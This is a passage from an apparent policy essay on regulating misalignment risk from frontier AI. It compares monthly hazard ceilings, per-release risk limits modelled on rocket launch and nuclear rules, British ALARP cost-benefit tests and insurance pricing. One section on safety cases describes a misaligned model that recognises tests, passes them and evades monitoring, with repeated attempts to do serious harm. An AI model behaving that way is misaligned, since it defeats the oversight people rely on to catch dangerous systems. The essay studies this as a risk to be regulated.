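In the model introduced earlier for its treatment of hazard rates, Gan asks whether a regulator can promise a ceiling on monthly danger and a limit on delay at the same time. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, which Gan attributes to misalignment. The model covers the same 18-month period as the AI Futures Project's example and separates two sources of danger, which correspond to the state and step risks described earlier:

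hazard per month = (state + step × speed) × e^(−S).

State is the monthly danger of operating a model at a given capability level. Step is the danger per unit of capability gained, and speed is the number of units gained per month. S is the accumulated knowledge from safety research, which reduces both kinds of danger. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

If safety research achieves nothing and a company halves its speed, the monthly step hazard falls by half but lasts twice as long, so its total does not change. The total state hazard doubles, because the company spends twice as long with each model. Slowing down therefore helps only if the company learns enough in the extra time to outweigh the added exposure.

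Gan assumes that companies obey the rule, that their computing power doubles every six months regardless, and that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts. In this model, state risk and step risk contribute equally to the hazard at full speed, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. Nobody has measured these proportions.

If companies develop at full speed, the hazard for the whole industry rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and allows development to run at most twelve months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, that would take at least 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and companies have 30 months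 in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the twelve-month limit on delay.

One rule that can work devotes all computing power to safety research for the first year. By then computing power has quadrupled, so companies can repeat the original path of development with an eighth of it and devote the rest to safety. If safety research is as productive as assumed, this rule leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% when development proceeds at full speed. If safety research is 69% as productive as assumed, the lowest level at which the rule stays within the ceiling, the chance is 8%. The drawback is that customers receive no AI services for 30 months.

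All of these percentages rest on the judgments in the AI Futures Project's example. Gan took the 18 months, the 75%, the 40%, the three companies and the year of delay from it, and used it to derive the productivity of safety research. Gan treated the proposed regulation as a one-year pause and calculated how productive research would have to be for the pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The result was that each month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. The 8% therefore depends on a guess about how well regulation would work, so it cannot be evidence that regulation would work.

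Other forecasters start much lower than 75%. Gan cites a group that put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. When Gan lowers the starting figure and reduces the ceiling in proportion, the required productivity does not change. The result about which promises a regulator can keep therefore does not depend on the 75%, but the estimates of remaining risk do.

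The assumption that companies obey also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses nearly the same model to study three companies racing for a commercial prize. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, the companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on their research, chosen for their joint benefit, would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. This favours a limit that a regulator imposes on every developer. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not restrict how fast they develop AI.

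### Spreading a one-time risk over more months

A monthly cap limits the risk a company takes in any one month, but not the number of months in which it takes risk. A company could therefore meet the cap by spreading the same total risk over more months.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and, if it is, would cause a catastrophe after one month on average. Its risk in the first month is 6.3%, which exceeds a monthly cap of 1%. The developer then restricts the model's access so that a misaligned version would take a year on average to cause a catastrophe. The first month's risk falls to 0.8%, which meets the cap, and each later month adds less. But the total over the first year is still 6.3%. If the developer keeps using the model, the total approaches 10% with or without the restrictions.

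Gan's model has the same weakness. A ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe stays below 77%, which is higher than the 75% chance when development runs at full speed. The 8% result is much lower because the hazard stays well under the ceiling for most of the period. Delay can also increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety stretches development to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the effect of a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe ranged from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction.

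A defender of the cap can reply that the extra time is useful if the developer spends it looking for problems. Suppose the developer of the 10% model would take three months on average to discover that it was misaligned, and would then withdraw it. A misaligned model would have a 75% chance of acting before it was discovered without restrictions and a 20% chance with them, so the restrictions would reduce the lifetime risk from 7.5% to 2%. In Gan's scenario, an extra month of safety research reduces the total danger if it comes early. After about month 16 it increases the total danger, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the later danger remains to be reduced.

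This reply depends on how much the developer learns, which a monthly cap does not regulate. Gan suggests limiting the cumulative hazard directly. The AI Futures Project's 40% could serve as that limit, which would give each company a total hazard of 0.17. A company running a 1% risk each month would reach that total in 17 months. Without a monthly cap as well, a company could take on the whole 0.17 in a single month, a risk of about 16%, so a regulator would have reason to use both limits.

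The assessors could also count a model's whole lifetime risk in the month of its release. The restricted model would then count as 10%, or as 2% if the developer could show that it would discover misalignment within three months on average. Neither figure would meet the cap, and spreading the risk over more months would not help the developer. The assessors would also count the slow harms that a twelve-month scope leaves out. But they would then judge each release by its own lifetime risk, and the month would matter only for adding up releases close together.

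## The case for a limit on each release

If assessors count a model's whole lifetime risk at its release, a regulator could replace the yearly limit with a limit on each release. The rule might allow each release at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people over the whole time the model is in use.

A developer decides once whether to release a model, and the 1% credence is about that one model. To compare this credence with the limit, the developer multiplies it by the chance that a misaligned model would cause such an accident before its retirement, without having to estimate the year. In the worked example that chance was 63%, which gave a lifetime risk of 0.63%, or 63 times the limit.

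A limit on each release makes the hazard rate matter less than a yearly limit does, though the rate can still matter. Suppose two assessors have a 1% credence that a model is misaligned, but one thinks a misaligned model would take a month on average to cause a disaster and the other thinks six months. Their estimates of the risk are 1.00% and 0.86% for the first year, but 1.00% and 0.98% for two years of use. If the developer publishes the model's weights, use has no clear end, and both estimates are 1%. Assessors who expect average waits of ten years and a hundred years still differ by a factor of about ten over two years of use. As with the yearly limit, a regulator can ignore the hazard rate if the credence itself is below the limit.

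However, a limit that covered only new releases would require approval for replacing a model but not for keeping it longer, even when replacing it is safer. If a developer keeps its model for four years instead of two, the lifetime risk rises from 0.63% to 0.86%, an increase of 0.23 percentage points. Replacing the model after two years with one that had only a 0.1% chance of being misaligned would add 0.06 points. A regulator could fix this by approving each model for a set time and treating any extension as a new decision.

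### How rocket launches are licensed

American law already limits the risk from each rocket flight. Under the *Safety criteria* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company may launch a rocket only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 1 in 10,000 and no member of the public has more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. For people who work at neighbouring sites, the limits are 2 in 10,000 expected casualties in total and a 1 in 100,000 chance for any one person. None of these limits depends on how many rockets the company launches in a year.

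An expected number of casualties is different from the probability of an accident. The Range Commanders Council, which issues common safety standards for US test ranges, shows the difference with a hypothetical rocket in the supplement to an earlier edition of its *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020). The rocket has a 5% chance of failing, but most failures drop debris where nobody lives, and five kinds of failure hurt people.

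| Casualties | Probability | Contribution to expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 8 | 1 in a million | 8 in a million |
| 24 | 1 in a million | 24 in a million |
| 32 | 0.5 in a million | 16 in a million |
| 40 | 0.1 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Total | 12.6 in a million | 62 in a million |

The rocket meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, which is 100 in a million. Its expected casualties are about five times the probability that anyone gets hurt, because a harmful accident hurts about five people on average.

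The developer's model would fail this test. If a disaster killed 50 people, a lifetime risk of 0.63% would mean 0.32 expected deaths, more than 3,000 times the launch limit. To comply without making a misaligned model any less dangerous, the developer would need a credence in misalignment of about 1 in 300,000, whereas HSE's yearly limit required 1 in 2,000. The launch limit is so much stricter partly because it covers one flight. An industrial site whose only possible accident would kill 50 people has 0.01 expected deaths a year at HSE's limit. A hundred launches at the launch limit would add up to the same figure, although launch rules count serious injuries as well as deaths.

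Launch companies must also protect the public against rare but very harmful accidents. One way to comply is to show that any reasonably foreseeable failure of the rocket, regardless of its probability, would cause at most 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Alternatively, the company can fit a system that aborts a dangerous flight, or satisfy the regulator that the vehicle has demonstrated enough reliability.

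A similar rule for AI would assume that the model is misaligned and limit the harm it could then do. In the worked example, a misaligned model causes about 32 expected deaths, which would far exceed such a limit. The rule would spare developers and regulators from having to agree on the probability that the model is misaligned. They would still have to agree on how much harm a misaligned model could do despite the safeguards, which is hard to judge for a model more capable than any they have tested.

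### Limits for one mission and for a year

US test ranges also have a yearly limit. The current edition of the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) sets figures for both a single mission and a year. Each figure is an expected number of people harmed. The last column of the table divides the yearly figure by the single-mission figure.

| Whom the limit protects, and from what | One mission | One year | Missions at the full limit that reach the yearly figure |
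|---|---|---|---|
| Public, casualties | 100 in a million | 3,000 in a million | 30 |
| Public, deaths | 30 in a million | 1,000 in a million | 33 |
| Mission personnel, casualties | 300 in a million | 30,000 in a million | 100 |
| Mission personnel, deaths | 300 in a million | 10,000 in a million | 33 |

The mission limit takes priority over the yearly limit. For the public, the standard says that the risk of a mission "must not" exceed its limit, while the yearly risk "should not". The council says this is because a range commander decides whether to authorise a particular flight, and the limit should match that decision. The commander may approve a mission above the limit when the national need warrants it, but has to document the decision in a formal waiver.

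The same reasoning applies to AI. When a board approves a new model, a limit on each release lets it judge whether this model is too dangerous, and anyone who overrides the limit has to do so under their own name. A yearly total makes it easier for managers to blame an excess on that year's other releases. Allowing waivers is also risky, since an AI company or a government could cite competition with a rival country as a national need every time.

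The council also has a rule for uncertain estimates, which matters because it accepts that the 90% confidence bounds on a launch risk can span several powers of ten. If the calculated risk is below a third of the limit, the range need not analyse the uncertainty. Otherwise, it has to check that the launch would still comply with the uncertainty included. The 2020 supplement gives an example in which an analysis fails because of its uncertainty, even though its central estimate is lower than that of a more precise analysis that passes.

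Uncertainty about a credence works in a similar way. Suppose a developer thinks the lifetime risk of a model is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. On a scale of powers of ten, the middle of that range is 1 in 10,000, which is the limit proposed above. The average is about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. A developer that reports a "typical" estimate will therefore understate the risk, and greater uncertainty will make the understatement larger.

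The supplement suggests that even a careful launch analysis is accurate only to within a factor of about three in either direction, and that a crude one might be wrong by a factor of about 300. The council presents these as assumed values. Launch analysts can at least draw on flight records, population maps and the physics of falling debris, but people estimating whether a model has harmful goals have nothing comparable to use.

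### When danger rises for a short time

Nuclear regulators deal with temporary risks that follow from a single decision. A power station sometimes has to keep running while a backup generator or pump is being repaired. The risk of reactor core damage is higher until the equipment is back in service. Analysts use the size of the increase to decide how long the equipment may be out of service.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers changes to operating rules of this kind in NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021). The measure is the core-damage probability that the temporary arrangement adds:

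added probability = (frequency with the equipment out − normal frequency) × duration.

As an invented example, suppose the frequency of core damage is normally 20 in a million per year and rises to 200 in a million per year while a generator is out of service for 14 days. The outage adds a probability of 180 in a million multiplied by 14/365, or about 7 in a million.

The outage makes the plant ten times as dangerous for two weeks, but raises its average risk over the year by only about a third. An operator who looked only at the yearly average might not distinguish this plant from one that is slightly worse all year. The difference matters because the operator can reduce the risk during those two weeks, for example by postponing other repairs until the generator is back. De Vries and colleagues objected to lifetime limits on bridges for a related reason, that a bridge can meet such a limit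 despite a dangerous year if its other years are safe enough.

An AI developer could use the nuclear calculation when it temporarily weakens a safeguard, but it would also have to include the credence that the model is misaligned. Suppose the developer of the 1% model switches off some monitoring for 14 days, and this raises the hazard rate of a misaligned model from 0.5 to 5 a year. The risk of a disaster in those two weeks rises from about 0.02% to 0.17%, which is nearly nine times HSE's limit for a whole year.

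The nuclear calculation converts two yearly frequencies into a probability for one episode, which is the reverse of converting a credence into a yearly figure. The probability is the useful figure for a regulator who has to rule on one episode or one release.

### A probability bound in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. With a limit on each release, an AI developer's safety case could end in a single claim, for example that the chance that this release causes an accident killing 50 or more people is below 1 in 10,000. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also judges one release at a time. Koessler and colleagues suggest a veto for regulators, which would fit such a claim better than it fits their twelve-month period.

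The developer could reach the bound by arguing that the chance of misalignment is at most 1% and that, with safeguards, a misaligned model has at most a 1% chance of causing the accident. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000, which is valid only if the second figure applies to the misaligned models that are likely to reach release. Such a model would have passed the developer's tests, perhaps by recognising them as tests, so it may also be unusually good at evading the monitoring. Experiments in which the safeguards stop ordinary models from misbehaving are therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would stop such a model.

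The developer also has to show that a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts gives 99% protection over the model's lifetime. Suppose monitoring has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt by a misaligned model to do serious harm, and the model makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, so the lifetime risk is again 0.63%. If the developer withdraws the model after the first attempt it detects, the chance that the model succeeds is about 1%, because it will probably lose its access after its first try. The bound therefore depends on how the developer responds to an alarm as well as on how reliable the alarm is.

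A mistake in the safety case could also use up the whole limit. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety case contains a serious error, and the risk would be 10% in that case, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk. Scientists face the same problem when they try to bound the danger of a physics experiment or of contaminating Mars. A developer that claims a bound of 1 in 10,000 has to be at least that confident in its reasoning, or show that the consequences of being wrong would be small.

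A regulator could also apply the limit to a training run, since a developer decides once whether to start it. The limit would then cover harm the model causes during training or internal testing, before any public release. The evidence would be weaker, because the developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The developer's credence must cover every model the run might produce, including ones with abilities nobody predicted. The developer could update the safety case as training proceeds, with a fixed point at which it must stop if the bound no longer holds.

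### Ten releases in one year

The main objection to a limit on each release is that it allows any number of releases. If a developer releases ten models in a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the total is about 1 in 1,000, provided the chances are independent. That is five times HSE's yearly limit for a major industrial site. Under the limit on each release, every one of the ten is acceptable. (Models that share a fault would have a lower total, but a single fault would then affect all of them.)

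If a developer releases similar models at a steady rate, the lifetime risks of one year's releases add up to the total risk in any one year, even though some of the danger from those releases falls in later years. The sum can therefore be compared with a yearly limit. Suppose the developer in the worked example releases one model every year and keeps each in use for two years. In any given year, the new model contributes 0.39% and the previous year's model contributes 0.24%. Their sum is 0.63%, which is the lifetime risk of one release. The yearly risk is therefore roughly the number of releases a year multiplied by the lifetime risk of each, with no separate terms for the hazard rate or the time in use. If the developer is releasing models at an increasing rate, the sum of lifetime risks is higher than the current year's risk, which gives some warning of higher risk in later years.

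Limits on single acts are often set to meet a yearly total. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended a limit of 1 in 10,000 expected casualties for each launch or re-entry, to keep the yearly risk to people on the ground three times lower than that from conventional aviation. It based the comparison on conditions at the time. If the number of flights doubles and nothing else changes, the yearly risk doubles too, and the limit on each flight no longer keeps it that low.

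The usual remedy is to set a yearly risk budget and divide it among the releases. HSE's 1 in 5,000 a year, split equally among ten releases, leaves 1 in 50,000 for each. The developer could instead use half the budget on one major release, at 1 in 10,000, and leave 1 in 90,000 for each of the other nine. A company that allowed more risk for a model it valued highly would then have to reduce risk elsewhere, by releasing fewer models or making the others safer.

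Test ranges have a looser version of this system. Each range periodically reviews the missions it has flown and those it expects to fly. If the risks it accepts add up to more than the yearly limit on average, it has to tighten its policy on single missions. Thirty missions a year at the full per-mission limit for public casualties would reach the yearly limit, so a range that expected to fly sixty would need to halve their average risk. Under this system, a commander doesn't have to refuse a launch late in the year because of earlier launches.

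Correcting the policy afterwards is riskier for AI. A range can tolerate a year slightly above its limit because its limits allow only a few thousandths of a casualty a year. If a developer released ten models, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a much larger disaster, it would already have taken the extra risk by the time of the review, and it might be unable to recall a model whose weights it had published. Requiring the developer to stay within a budget from the start is safer, but this needs a forecast of how many models it will release. A developer that cannot predict this could use at most half of the remaining budget for each release. The budget would never run out, but if the developer used half each time, the fifth release would get only 1/32 of the original budget.

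If the budget follows the calendar year, a developer could use one full budget in late December and another in early January. A limit on the total over any twelve consecutive months prevents this. If the regulator divides an industry-wide limit among developers, a new company would need a share that existing ones might not want to give up.

### What counts as one release

How strict a limit on each act is depends on how the act is defined. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, separated the risk analyses for launch and re-entry and gave each its own budget of 1 in 10,000 expected casualties. A spacecraft that goes up and comes back may therefore impose up to 2 in 10,000 in total, twice what it could if the same budget covered the whole trip. The 2020 supplement devotes several pages to where a mission begins and ends. A launch to orbit normally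 begins at lift-off and ends when the vehicle reaches orbit, but a rocket carried into the air by an aircraft begins its flight when it separates. The re-entry of a rocket's upper stage counts as a separate mission from the re-entry of its payload.

AI releases are harder to separate. A developer might first use a model internally, then give access to a few customers, then to the public, and finally publish the weights. If each stage has its own limit, the developer can divide a release that would fail into several that pass. If the stages share one limit, the developer has to include public use in its estimate before employees start using the model.

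One solution is to keep a running total of the model's risk and count only what each stage adds to it. Suppose that a misaligned model would have a hazard rate of 0.05 a year in internal use and 0.5 a year once the public has access. Over two years, the risk is 0.095% with internal use alone and 0.63% if the public has access from the start, so public access adds about 0.54 percentage points. Adding the full risks of the two stages would give 0.73%, which counts some of the risk twice, because a model that was misaligned in internal use is still misaligned when customers get it. With a limit on the running total, the developer would gain nothing by adding more stages.

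Developers may change a model's training or instructions many times a year, and a full safety case for each small change would take more work than it was worth. The Range Commanders Council lets ranges manage risk by the yearly total alone, but only for frequent operations whose risk is at most about a hundredth of the mission limit. For the public, that is about one expected casualty per million missions, so it would take 3,000 such missions to reach the yearly figure. An AI regulator could group minor updates under one yearly allowance and judge each major model separately. The developer would have to show that an update was minor, since even a short period of further training could change a model's goals.

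## Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

A limit on each release gives a developer no reason to make a model safer once the model meets the limit. Under British safety law, an operator whose risk is below the tolerability limit must still make that risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent. This comparison can cover the whole life of the activity, so an AI developer can use its credence that a model is misaligned without converting it to a yearly figure.

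### The legal duty

The main case is Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

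The burden of proof is therefore on the operator, who must adopt even measures that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject because they cost somewhat more than they are worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for its own staff, gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

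In its withdrawn guidance on chemical sites, HSE reduced the demonstration that risks are as low as reasonably practicable to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" An AI developer might answer the first with longer testing, further training, closer monitoring and narrower access. The rest of the test concerns why the developer has not taken those measures.

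### Good practice as the starting point

In most ALARP decisions, an inspector compares the operator's precautions with relevant good practice, without any calculation. Relevant good practice means standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, which it settles through discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. An operator who wants to do something different has to show that the alternative works at least as well, and cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to argue for doing less.

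Good practice is different from common practice. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of the legal standard. A stricter standard also doesn't bind everyone just because a few firms have adopted it. Under these rules, an AI company could not defend a weak safeguard by pointing out that all its competitors use the same one, and it would not automatically have to adopt a rival's unusual precaution.

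For a new technology there may be no relevant good practice. HSE advises operators to follow existing good practice where it applies, then ask whether further measures would reduce the risk. It presumes that operators will take those measures unless a comparison of the risk and the sacrifice rules them out. Common sense is often enough for that comparison, and HSE suggests a formal cost-benefit analysis for harder cases.

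### Comparing cost with harm averted

The analyst first works out how many deaths a measure would prevent on average and multiplies that number by an official value for preventing one death. Dividing the cost of the measure by the result gives the proportion factor:

proportion factor = cost of measure ÷ (expected deaths averted × value of preventing a death).

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of this is for the human loss, and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British pipeline operators, uses about £2.5 million, an older HSE figure adjusted for inflation.

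*The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, explains that these sums are values for small changes in the risk of death, not prices for a human life. If a measure lowers the risk to each of 100,000 people by 1 in 100,000, it prevents one death on average. HSE's figure then amounts to about £23 per person for that reduction in risk.

A measure is grossly disproportionate if its proportion factor is too high, but no court has said how high. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's note for inspectors of hazardous installations, sets the factor at 1 or 2 for risks just above the broadly acceptable level and at least 10 for risks at the tolerability limit. UKOPA recommends 10 for pipelines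 generally.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* also limits what an operator may count as a cost. The operator may include installation, training, maintenance and lost production, but must subtract any savings. If production is only postponed, the operator may count little more than the interest on it. An AI developer that delayed a release could count the sales it permanently lost, which might be most of the delayed sales if a newer model will soon replace this one. It could not argue that it was unable to afford a measure, because HSE ignores a firm's ability to pay.

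In the checklist's worked example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE multiplies the yearly chance by the plant's expected life of 25 years, then by the value of preventing the deaths and injuries. This makes eliminating the risk worth about £9,300. With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to £93,000.

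HSE needed the 25 years because it started with a yearly frequency. A developer that starts with a credence already has a probability for the model's whole time in use, so it doesn't need to factor in a number of years.

### Halving the probability of misalignment

In the running example, the model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and a lifetime risk of 0.63% over two years of use. Extra training that halved the chance of misalignment to 0.5% would lower the lifetime risk by 0.32 percentage points. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the training would prevent about 3.2 deaths on average, worth about £7.2 million at HSE's value for preventing a death. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to pay up to about £72 million for the training.

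Suppose the training costs £20 million. Each death prevented then costs about £6.3 million, a proportion factor of 2.8. On these figures alone, the cost would be grossly disproportionate if the limit were 2, the Sizewell B figure for low risks to the public, but not if it were 10.

UKOPA does the same calculation with yearly figures, dividing a measure's yearly cost by the number of deaths it prevents each year. Spread over two years, the training costs £10 million a year and prevents about 1.6 deaths a year, so each death prevented again costs £6.3 million. Dividing a lifetime risk by the years of use doesn't change the result here because the developer divides the cost by the same number.

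The method also copes well with several releases. If the same training method would halve the chance of misalignment in five similar models, the developer should count the deaths prevented by all five, which makes the method worth about £36 million before any factor. Averages add up whether or not the models share a fault, so the developer does not have to estimate how alike they are, as it would under a yearly limit. (The sum is slightly too high if a disaster with one model would lead the developer to withdraw the others.)

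The credence remains a much larger source of uncertainty than the factor. If one assessor puts the chance of misalignment at 0.1% and another at 10%, the most that the developer must spend on halving it ranges from £7 million to £720 million. According to HSE's checklist, inputs to these analyses can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A cost above the threshold but less than three times as large therefore doesn't count as clearly excessive, unless the operator has already used the most cautious inputs. A developer that relied on a 1% estimate and refused to spend £150 million, about twice the £72 million threshold for that estimate, would not have shown that the cost was clearly excessive.

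When the science is too uncertain to rule out a measure with confidence, HSE tells its inspectors to apply the precautionary principle, under which an operator should adopt measures that seem reasonable at first sight. For the principle to apply, HSE requires empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. Misalignment arguably meets that condition, so a regulator could insist on inexpensive, sensible precautions before anyone agrees on the probability that a model is misaligned.

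The £72 million is misleading because the release is far above HSE's limit. To meet the inspectors' line for accidents that kill 1,000 or more people, the developer would need a credence of about 1 in 39,000. At that level, halving the credence again would be worth only about £18,000, or £180,000 with a factor of 10. For a disaster of this size, the cost test would require little spending from a large AI company once it was under the limit, although the company would still have to follow good practice.

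### A disaster that kills 8 billion people

The result is very different if a misaligned model could kill everyone. The table shows how much the same measure, which halves the credence from 1% to 0.5%, would be worth for disasters of different sizes.

| Deaths in the disaster | Expected deaths averted | Value at £2,264,000 per death | Value with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | £360,000 | £3.6 million |
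| 1,000 | 3.2 | £7.2 million | £72 million |
| 1 million | 3,200 | £7.2 billion | £72 billion |
| 8 billion | 25 million | £57 trillion | £570 trillion |

The measure in the last row is worth more than half of the world's yearly output, even without the factor. The values in that row are well outside the range they were meant for. Each person's risk of death falls by 0.32 percentage points, which is about 30 times the whole yearly risk that HSE tolerates for a member of the public, and the total is £7,200 for every person alive. But even if the value of preventing a death were cut to a thousandth, the measure would still be worth £57 billion, so the developer would have to adopt almost any measure that worked.

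The developer would still have to adopt the next measure, and the one after that, because the remaining risk of 0.32% amounts to 25 million expected deaths. The most effective measure is not to release the model, which would avert 51 million expected deaths, worth about £114 trillion. If the release would earn the developer £10 billion, then with a disproportion factor of 10, giving up that money would be grossly disproportionate only if the lifetime risk were below about 1 in 18 million.

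HSE does not normally treat abandoning an activity as a safety measure. It says that where the "very essence" of a business depends on a particular design, it could not reject the design in order to stop the business, and could ask only for the risks of the design to be made ALARP. It expects such cases to be rare, since a business can usually achieve its purpose in several ways. An AI company might say that releasing the most capable models is the essence of its business. A regulator could reply that the business is selling AI services, which the company can do with an older model or, later, with a safer one. If the regulator is right, delaying the release is another option for reducing risk, and the company has to take it.

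The other way to avoid that conclusion is to count the benefits that the public would lose. HSE's checklist excludes these by allowing only costs that fall on the operator. It would not count a treatment that patients got later, or never, because a developer held back its model. If a regulator did count such benefits, the release in the example would have to be worth more than £114 trillion, or save more than 51 million lives, to be justified. With the factor, both thresholds would be ten times higher.

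HSE's rules do contain a similar argument. Scaffolding fans protect passers-by from falling objects, but the workers who put them up may fall. If that danger is greater than the one the fans remove, even with proper precautions, HSE says that they should not be put up. Someone could reason in the same way about AI if they believed that delaying it would lead to more deaths from untreated disease than misalignment would cause. The regulator would then be comparing two speculative death tolls, and gross disproportion, which is supposed to favour safety, would give little help in choosing between them.

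### Proposals to apply ALARP to frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI companies could copy the many industries that set an upper and a lower risk threshold and apply the ALARP duty between them. A company over a threshold would add safety measures, estimate the risk again and repeat the process. They think one advantage is that ALARP may keep companies reducing risk after they have met the upper limit.

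*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan at the University of York, puts more weight on when developers think about safety. It criticises existing safety cases for AI because they mostly justify a release by testing the finished model. The three point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only one step. They want AI developers to consider earlier choices as well, such as changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or weighing the dangers of a new design whose reasoning would be harder for people to follow.

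Timing also affects what is reasonably practicable. HSE accepts that a safety measure can be too expensive to add to an existing plant even if every new plant must have it. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk in the 1,000-death example and would cost £20 million if the developer planned it before training, but £500 million if it had to retrain the finished model. With a spending limit of £72 million, the developer would have to take the precaution if it were considered before training but could refuse it afterwards. A regulator that looked only at finished models would therefore reward developers for waiting until after training to consider precautions. HSE avoids this for industrial projects by requiring operators to consider the risks of the whole life cycle at the design stage, when HSE can still reject the design.

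ALARP is already a standard technique outside AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, includes it among the methods for deciding how much risk to tolerate. Many frontier AI developers instead judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline, such as the risk from competitors' models. An ALARP assessment also starts from a baseline, usually the present situation, but the operator uses the baseline to estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk. The operator cannot justify a risk by pointing out that others already impose a similar one.

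### Objections

One complaint is that the test is too vague to enforce. HSE says there is "no simple formula" for computing what is ALARP, and its guidance on the disproportion factor is inconsistent. In its checklist HSE calls a factor above 10 unlikely, but in its note on hazardous installations it asks for at least 10 at the limit. A company with good lawyers could exploit this. HSE regards the flexibility as an advantage because operators can choose the precautions that suit them. Operators also bear the burden of proof, so unclear cases should go against them. That defence relies on inspectors knowing the industry well enough to recognise a missing precaution. For the largest disasters the vagueness matters less, because the difference between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10 is small compared with the disagreement about the probability that the model is misaligned.

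A more serious difficulty is that agreed good practice settles most ALARP cases, and alignment has none. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, and adds that the practices now emerging at AI companies often conflict with established risk management. A developer can in principle follow HSE's procedure for new technology, but must then know how much a measure reduces the risk. The developer can estimate the measure's cost quite well but can hardly estimate this benefit. The running example assumes that the extra training halves the chance of misalignment, but no experiment has measured such an effect for a model that might hide its goals.

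The precautionary principle helps with measures that are cheap and plausibly useful. It helps less in choosing between two expensive ones, such as a year of interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) and a year of stricter monitoring. A regulator could start with a minimum list that most specialists accept and revise it as evidence comes in, much as HSE keeps reviewing what it accepts as good practice. But an early list might give companies false confidence, since nobody would have tested the measures on it against a dangerous model.

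A developer can pass the cost test with a very dangerous model if making it safer is expensive enough. Suppose that the cheapest way to halve the credence in the 1,000-death example cost £300 million, more than four times the £72 million that the developer would have to spend at a factor of 10. The developer could then release the model without the improvement, with a first-year risk almost 400 times the limit on the inspectors' line. HSE rules this out, saying that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. UKOPA says that an activity above the upper limit cannot continue without immediate risk reduction. Koessler and colleagues' two thresholds would have the same effect for AI.

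ALARP therefore has to be combined with a ceiling on risk, and HSE states its ceiling as a yearly frequency. A developer that used HSE's ceiling would still have to convert its credence that the model is misaligned into a yearly frequency to find out whether the cost test applied to the release. If the ceiling were on the lifetime risk of each release, the developer could use the same probability for the ceiling and the cost test.

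## Putting the risk into yearly insurance terms

The tests described so far help a regulator decide whether a developer may release a model and how much it must spend on safety. An insurer has to price the risk that remains. A typical business policy lasts twelve months, after which the insurer can raise the price, change the terms or decline to renew. To price a policy against misalignment, an insurer would therefore need the first-year risk from the conversion formula and the amount it might have to pay.

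### Expected loss and the 1-in-200 line

Suppose a disaster caused by the developer's model would cost the insurer $10 billion. With a 1% credence that the model is misaligned and a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, the first-year risk is 0.39%. The expected loss is that probability multiplied by the cost, or about $39 million. If the developer keeps the model for a second year, the expected loss in that year is about $24 million.

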